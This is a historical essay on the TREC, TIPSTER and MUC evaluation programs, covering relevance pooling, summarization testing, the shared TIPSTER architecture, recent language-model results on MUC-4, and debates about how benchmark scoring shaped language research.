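Scoring a search requires knowing which documents are relevant. Judging every document for every topic would have taken more than 100 million judgments, and relevant documents are so rare that a random sample would have had to be enormous. NIST instead used pooling, which means judging only the documents that at least one system ranked near the top.

Suppose three systems search a large collection for the same topic, and the top three documents from each go into a pool. An assessor reads the pooled documents and finds that documents 1, 2, 4 and 6 are relevant.

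| System | Top three documents | Relevant | Precision at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2/3 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 1 | 3/3 |
| C | 5, 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 2/3 |

Precision at a cutoff is the number of relevant documents above the cutoff, divided by the cutoff. The three lists have nine places but only six different documents, so the assessor has six to read. System A found two of the four known relevant documents, but recall is less certain than precision because there may be other relevant documents that no system ranked in its top three.

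TREC pooled the top 100 documents from each set of results. Harman's *Document Detection Data Preparation* reports that the first round's pools averaged 1,462 documents per topic and ranged from 611 to 2,893. The assessors were retired analysts, and one person judged all the documents for a topic to keep the standard consistent.

Systems could submit longer lists, but any document that nobody had judged counted as irrelevant. Precision at 100 is therefore a particularly safe measure, because it uses only judged documents. According to Harman's *Document Detection Overview*, NIST at first accepted only 200 documents per topic, which made the scores inaccurate beyond about 40% recall. Raising the limit to 1,000 mostly solved this.

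### Does pooling penalize new kinds of system?

Suppose a fourth system, D, appears a year later and returns documents 2, 7 and 8. Document 7 is relevant, but none of the earlier systems found it, so no assessor read it. D's official precision is 1/3 when it should be 2/3. Harman acknowledged in 1993 that systems with very different methods might be marked down for this reason. This would be a serious flaw in a research program, since the most original system could be marked down the most.

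The first evidence was indirect. At TREC-1 the systems found surprisingly different documents, which made the pool broad. In the last TIPSTER Phase I evaluation, the contractors submitted many additional results for the TREC-2 topics. On the routing task, only about 8% of the possible number of documents were new to the assessors. Harman took this as a sign that the search for new documents was leveling off, at least for the systems of the time.

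Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, summarize two direct tests, one at NIST and one at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology. Both found the judgments complete enough for most topics. Topics with many relevant documents probably had more that nobody had found, so NIST began to choose narrower topics. Neither study found that the gaps favored particular systems, and the Melbourne study found that the judgments were fair even to systems that had contributed nothing to the pool.

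I trust these results for comparing the systems of the 1990s. They are weaker evidence about later systems, because neither study could include methods invented later. A system that ranks documents on a different basis could find many that no earlier system had ranked highly.

Assessors also disagree about relevance. NIST had several people judge the same topics independently and rescored the systems with each set of judgments. The comparisons between systems stayed stable. TREC scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two systems than for measuring what share of all relevant documents either one finds.

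### Growth and measured progress

The number of participating groups grew from 25 at TREC-1 to 56 at TREC-7, in 1998. From TREC-4 on, NIST added smaller tasks, called tracks, on subjects such as Spanish documents, corrupted text and, later, recorded speech. By TREC-7 the main collection had more than 1.6 million documents. Gee's *TIPSTER Phase III Accomplishments* gives the number of topics as 300, which looks too low, because the topics for TREC-4 were already numbered up to 250 and each of the next three conferences added 50.

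TREC also produced better evidence of progress than the MUC event scores did. Researchers at Cornell University kept the version of their search system, SMART, from each of the seven conferences and ran every version on all seven ad hoc tests. On every test, the 1998 version did markedly better than the 1992 version. Voorhees and Harman estimate that effectiveness had about doubled. A search that returned three good documents in the top ten in 1992 would return about six in 1998. Absolute scores fell as the topics became harder, so without these reruns the systems might have seemed to be getting worse.

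Developers of the later versions could study the earlier tests, which may have inflated some of the gains. But the improvement also held on the TREC-7 test, which was new to every version. SMART was only one system, though Voorhees and Harman considered it representative because others performed comparably. The SMART results are much stronger evidence than the figure in NIST's *TIPSTER Text Program* (2000), which credits Phase I with raising recall in document detection from roughly 30% to as high as 75% but does not identify the systems or tests compared.

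TREC outlived TIPSTER. DARPA, NIST and other agencies went on sponsoring it, and NIST scheduled TREC-8 for November 1999.

### Testing summaries by their use

Summarization, which TIPSTER added in Phase III, was harder to score. An answer key can list the victim of a kidnapping, but two good summaries of the same article may have few sentences in common. The Summarization Analysis Conference (SUMMAC) mainly tested whether summaries were useful. A person read a summary tailored to a particular topic and decided whether the document was relevant to that topic. The organizers compared these decisions with relevance judgments based on the full text.

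If the decisions agree, an analyst can read the summaries and skip most of the documents. Gee thought that summarization could cut the text a user has to read by as much as 60 to 80%, but presented this as the technology's potential, not as a SUMMAC result. The test is limited because a summary can show that an article is about a bombing without giving the date or the number of victims. Gee suggested that any later evaluation should also test whether summaries contain the answers to specific questions.

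### The common architecture

The planners of Phase II noticed that the contractors had all built similar components. They wanted an architecture of standard functions and connections that would let an agency replace one company's component with another's. Researchers with a new method for one step would also no longer have to build a whole system around it.

The central idea was the annotated document, in which the original text never changes and each component adds notes that point to parts of it. For example, one component might mark the names in a newspaper report, and the next could use those marks to find out who had bought which company. To work together, the components only need to use the same format for their notes.

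The government asked a committee of contractors to design the shared architecture in six months. Grishman, who chaired the committee, writes in *Building an Architecture* that none of its members had written an architecture before. Components from several contractors worked together in demonstrations in November 1994 and May 1995, but after two years the design still had gaps, including how to report errors and how to run several processes at once. In the fall of 1995, a contractor from outside the committee built a design from the written specification and interpreted it in unexpected ways. The members had been relying on an "oral tradition" that wasn't in the document.

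Gee says that the architecture did not achieve its goals, and blames the early end of TIPSTER, the unfinished design and the government's inability to enforce the standard. In some projects the government did not even insist on the standard. The early end can only be part of the explanation, because the design was already behind schedule in Phase II.

Corbin and Temin say more about what went wrong in *TIPSTER Lessons Learned*. The contractors were doing their research while the architecture was still changing, so they could not build on it. The committee couldn't agree on small components and settled for three large ones, and detection researchers couldn't make a standard document manager that was fast enough for them. A software platform for testing components, meant to help in Phase III, also came too late. Corbin and Temin think that five people working full time in one place could have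 finished the basic design in two or three months. They worked for the program's systems engineering contractor, which may explain why they wanted more systems engineers on the job, but Grishman also describes a committee without the right experience.

TREC required much less of its participants than the TIPSTER architecture did. Groups could keep their own software because NIST needed only a ranked list of documents, and they received a large collection with relevance judgments. Adopting the architecture meant rewriting code and possibly making it slower, and the benefits depended on other groups adopting it too.

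Contractors did exchange document managers and dictionaries, and the University of Sheffield in England based its General Architecture for Text Engineering (GATE) on the TIPSTER design. Gee reports that GATE was widely used in Europe by the end of the program. TIPSTER itself used GATE to deliver its unfinished test platform in a usable form.

### Demonstration systems and the end of the program

Individual agencies also paid for systems that applied the research to their own work. Gee's *The TIPSTER Text Program Overview* counts about 15 that agencies tested in operational settings, and reports that users found they could fill databases automatically from real documents. This shows that the technology could run outside the laboratory, but Gee gives no scores or savings to measure how much it helped. One aim was for analysts to adapt extraction systems easily themselves, but when Prange wrote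 in 1996, they still needed the developers or someone with a lot of training.

The sponsors had planned for Phase III to last three years, but they ran short of money and cut the third year. TIPSTER formally ended with a workshop on October 15, 1998.

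## What the programs changed in language research

MUC and TIPSTER both ended in 1998, but researchers still work on tasks that MUC defined, test systems on its texts and compare results in much the same way.

### The tasks

MUC-6's division of extraction into parts lasted longer than any of its event templates. A group could now work on names, coreference or relations without building a whole extraction system, and later evaluations took up these parts in different ways:

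| Evaluation | What it kept from MUC | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), run by NIST from 1999 to 2008 | names, coreference, relations and events | descriptions and pronouns counted as mentions of an entity, as names did; events became a matter of single sentences |
| Shared tasks of the Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), from 1999 | names and, later, coreference | systems marked up one kind of information in the text and filled in no templates |
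| Text Analysis Conference (TAC), from 2008 | slots for facts about people and organizations | systems gathered the facts from a large collection and added them to one database |

The move to single sentences made events much easier to handle. A system looks for a trigger, the word that most clearly signals an event, such as "attacked" or "resigned". It then looks for the arguments, which are the participants, time and place. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) still describes the task in these terms. In the MUC-6 sentence about Peter Kim, "hired" is the trigger and Kim is an argument, but only the surrounding text shows that the new employer is McCann. A system scored on that sentence alone would not lose points for missing McCann, as a MUC-6 system did.

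*Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE* (Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) connects this change with the spread of machine learning, since sentences were simpler and easier to annotate than whole documents. As a result, researchers paid less attention to working out which facts in a long report belong to the same event, the problem that had troubled the MUC-3 sites most.

### MUC-4 as a test for language models

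Work on whole documents has since revived, and researchers are using the MUC-4 data again. It consists of 1,700 articles with templates for six types of incident. A 2024 extension, MultiMUC, adds parallel versions in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, Korean and Russian.

Zubillaga and colleagues, whose study first appeared in January 2026, tested large language models on both. They gave a model the annotation guidelines and one article, and made it answer in a fixed format with one template per incident. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so they had it produce 64 answers for each article and compared several ways of choosing one:

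- *Majority voting* takes the most frequent answer. It helped little or not at all on MUC-4, and the researchers explain that in extraction the most common answer is often an empty one.
- *F1 voting* computes the F-measure between each answer and all the others, then takes the answer with the highest total. This is the answer most like the rest.
- *A trained selector* is a second model that has learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

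They also trained some of the models on MUC-4. A model first attempted each training text many times. The researchers kept the attempts closest to the answer key, together with the model's written reasoning, and trained the model on those. These are the main results for English, with Qwen3, an open model, as the example:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 without training on MUC-4, F1 voting | 24.3 |
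| GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) without training on MUC-4, one answer | 29.5 |
| ITERX, the best earlier system, trained on MUC-4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 trained on MUC-4, one answer | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 trained on MUC-4, F1 voting | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 trained on MUC-4, trained selector | 42.5 |
| Qwen3 trained on MUC-4, if the selector always chose the best answer | 58.3 |

Training raised Qwen3's score by more than 16 points with the same voting method. Some of this gain may come from learning the habits of the people who wrote the answer key rather than from understanding the articles better. Many questions about which incidents counted never got a written answer in 1991, so a model given only the guidelines must guess.

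The model trained on English also did well in most of the other languages. It scored about 30 in Arabic, Farsi and Russian, while the best earlier systems trained on those languages had scored between 20 and 24. The exception was Korean, where it scored 9.6 and the best earlier system had scored 23.9.

The top F-measure at MUC-4 in 1992 was 56, which cannot be compared directly with Qwen3's scores because those use CEAF-RME, a measure from 2023. CEAF measures match the system's answers one to one with those in the key, choosing the matches that give the highest total, and then compute an F-measure. The MUC scorer paired whole templates and compared them slot by slot, giving half a point for a near miss. It also covered 24 slots, while researchers now usually keep only the type of incident and five others, for the perpetrators, weapon, target and victim. A fair comparison would require rescoring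 the 1992 output with the new measure, much as Sundheim rescored the 1991 output for MUC-4.

MUC-4 is also no longer a blind test. Its texts and answer keys have been public for decades, so a language model may have seen them in training. The untrained models scored low, so there is no sign that they had memorized the answers.

### Testing becomes normal

By 1996 more than 100 institutions had taken part in a TIPSTER, MUC or TREC evaluation. Their researchers had to freeze a system before the test, have it scored by someone else's program and explain the result to competitors. Some were very open about failure. SRI's group, for example, published the low recall of TACITUS, the system it abandoned, and traced errors in FASTUS to particular bad merges.

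Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, shows how widely the use of published data and formal evaluation spread. At a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal measure. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. Of three 2010 papers that Liberman picked at random, two used ACE data.

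The two conferences were 27 years apart and of different kinds, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from MUC and TIPSTER. Information retrieval had used shared test collections since the 1960s, and DARPA's speech program adopted regular scoring before the text programs did. MUC brought these practices to text understanding.

### The case for regular scoring

Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this change of culture probably did more for language technology than better machine learning or the growth of digital text. His account begins with John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who in 1969 attacked speech recognition as a field of untested schemes. Pierce wrote of a typical project, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Liberman says there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

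Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, then proposed a speech program meant to answer Pierce's objections. NIST would score every system on shared data with an agreed measure, and participants would have to reveal their methods to one another. Many researchers disliked the idea, and some compared it to being back in first grade. But Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree with Liberman that the program restarted funding, and write that no other kind of program could have been funded in America at the time.

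Liberman gives two further reasons for its success. Because the scoring software was public, researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Sharing methods and results on the same data also became so valuable that many groups joined without funding.

SRI's quick gains with FASTUS, its MUC system, depended on constant retesting. TREC-1 attracted 25 groups, though TIPSTER had only four contractors for document detection.

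The evidence on funding is more mixed. The success of the speech program helped persuade several agencies to start TIPSTER, but regular scoring did not prevent budget cuts in TIPSTER's last year. Liberman also argues that sponsors kept paying because they could see progress over time. TREC's reruns of SMART could show that progress, but MUC's event scores could not, because the task kept changing.

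### Sparck Jones's objection

Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist who had worked on information retrieval for decades, thought that DARPA's tests showed much less than people assumed. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A language system is one part of a larger arrangement that includes people, their documents and their reasons for using the system.
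2. DARPA's tests leave out most of this. They measure a core ability, on the assumption that a system with a better core will be more useful.
3. The assumption is fairly natural for speech transcription, because the words spoken determine the right answer. Extraction has no such default. Nobody can say which facts in a text are the essential ones without knowing what they are for.
4. A MUC answer key therefore contains hidden decisions about use, and a high score shows only that a system can reproduce them.

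In one of her examples, "Ruritanian Nativists" kidnap the Grandian ambassador and cite Grandian misdeeds. If a template has a slot for the reason for the kidnapping, the right fill could be that the victim was a Grandian, a prominent Grandian or an official representative of Grandia. The purpose matters for simpler facts too. An analyst who gets an alert may not care which of two related companies it names, but confusing the two in a database could cause serious trouble.

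Sparck Jones credited controlled tests with encouraging useful tools such as name recognizers, and did not want to abolish them. She thought retrieval research had arrived at a solid statistical method, but that performance had leveled off at 30 to 40% precision in ordinary use. She believed researchers would now learn more by studying what people do with a search system than by pursuing small gains in average precision.

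Her explanation of the MUC scores is only partly right. She argues that systems did best on names, and worse on coreference, partly because people rarely disagree about names but do disagree about coreference. The MUC-6 annotators' trouble with coreference supports this. But she also says that the systems' deficiencies are not the main issue in extraction, and the event scores are evidence against that. On MUC-7's sample article, the two human annotators largely agreed on the answers, both scoring above 90%, while nearly all the systems scored around 40%. One article is not much evidence, however.

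However, two people can agree perfectly on an answer that isn't useful, such as the industry code for golf clubs when no analyst needs it. Her argument about use therefore still holds, and TIPSTER did little to answer it, since Gee's overview has no figures for how much the demonstration systems helped analysts.

The best reply is that tests with users are too slow and expensive to guide everyday research. SRI's developers could score FASTUS many times a day, but they couldn't have asked analysts to try each new version. Sparck Jones accepts part of this argument. Ordinary users never see a parser's output, for example, so researchers have to test it artificially.

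This is a good reason to use quick tests during development, but not to end a program without a test of use. In SUMMAC, people judged the relevance of documents from summaries, which showed that such a test was possible. Sparck Jones credited SUMMAC with this, though she thought that the tasks were not very demanding and that the organizers hadn't fully recorded the conditions of use.

TREC also shows how much search results can depend on what users type. When the University of Massachusetts switched its system from page-long topics to one-sentence summaries, it lost almost half of the relevant documents in its first 100 results. Proportionally, that loss is nearly as large as SMART's gain over six years of development, though the two figures come from different tests. A researcher who looked only at scores for long topics would have greatly overestimated how well the system worked for someone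 typing a single sentence.

Later evaluations partly addressed the objection. TAC, for example, focused on tasks that matter to end users and tested components within those tasks.

Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical language research at Bell Labs, has come to share some of these worries. Church and Hestness credit Wayne's program with making shared tasks and leaderboards common in speech, language, vision and machine learning, but warn that papers now report ever better numbers while offering less insight. They describe a large gap between scores on standard tests and performance on the tasks sponsors care about, and blame it partly on the assumption that training and test data come from the same population. In a small example of this gap at MUC-6, the best name finder lost about 11 points of recall when the same articles were printed in capitals.

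### Where the statistical turn came from

Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the field's main conferences went from having very few statistical papers in 1990 to having very few of any other kind a decade later. Liberman thinks that regular scoring encouraged this change. Language is full of ambiguity, so a program often has to guess which interpretation is right. FASTUS, for instance, had to decide whether "killing" was a noun or a verb. A statistical program can count how often each reading occurs in similar contexts and choose the more likely one. This method works well on a test that scores thousands of such choices. Making the guesses more accurate requires more examples, which makes shared data more valuable.

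The text programs can't have started the shift to probabilistic methods, though, because it began too early. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, analyzed the field's papers from 1978 to 2006 and dated the rise of these methods to 1988. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, connects that date with two papers, one by IBM researchers on machine translation and one of his own on labeling words by part of speech. MUC-2 took place in 1989, and TIPSTER's research began only in 1991.

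People who took part in the revival also named other causes. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, Church and Mercer (1993) thought the most immediate cause was perhaps the amount of text available. A collection of one million words had counted as large ten years earlier, but by 1993 many places had hundreds of millions. They thought the new emphasis on numerical evaluation helped too, because it suited statistical methods, but they didn't see it as the main cause. Church later pointed to the shortage of funding between 1987 and 1993, which made researchers more willing to try something modest that worked. Faster computers also mattered, since these methods depend on calculations over large amounts of text. None of these accounts measures how much each cause contributed.

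The best quantitative evidence for DARPA's influence comes from Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky's *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012). They sorted about 13,000 papers into topics and tracked how authors moved between them. They identified 1989 to 1994 as a distinct period, which they associated with MUC, DARPA's workshops and its tests of spoken questions about air travel. They found that these evaluations brought new people into the field and linked its early topics to modern probabilistic ones. Authors also became much more likely to keep publishing in the field.

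This shows where people went but not why. It also can't separate the influence of the text programs from that of speech research, because DARPA deliberately ran the two close together. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* called them "highly synergistic", and Weinstein (1994) describes a workshop where researchers in speech, text understanding, retrieval and translation discussed statistical methods and evaluation together. Speech researchers had more to teach at these meetings because they already had a statistical method that worked. MUC and TIPSTER probably helped such methods spread, but the methods came largely from speech research and from the IBM and Bell Labs groups.

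MUC's results are the clearest evidence that scoring was not enough. Four years after MUC-3 introduced automatic scoring, most systems at MUC-6 still relied on patterns like those of FASTUS, many of them written by hand. A likely reason is that answer keys were slow to write, so extraction groups had far fewer examples to learn from than researchers who could count words in millions of sentences.
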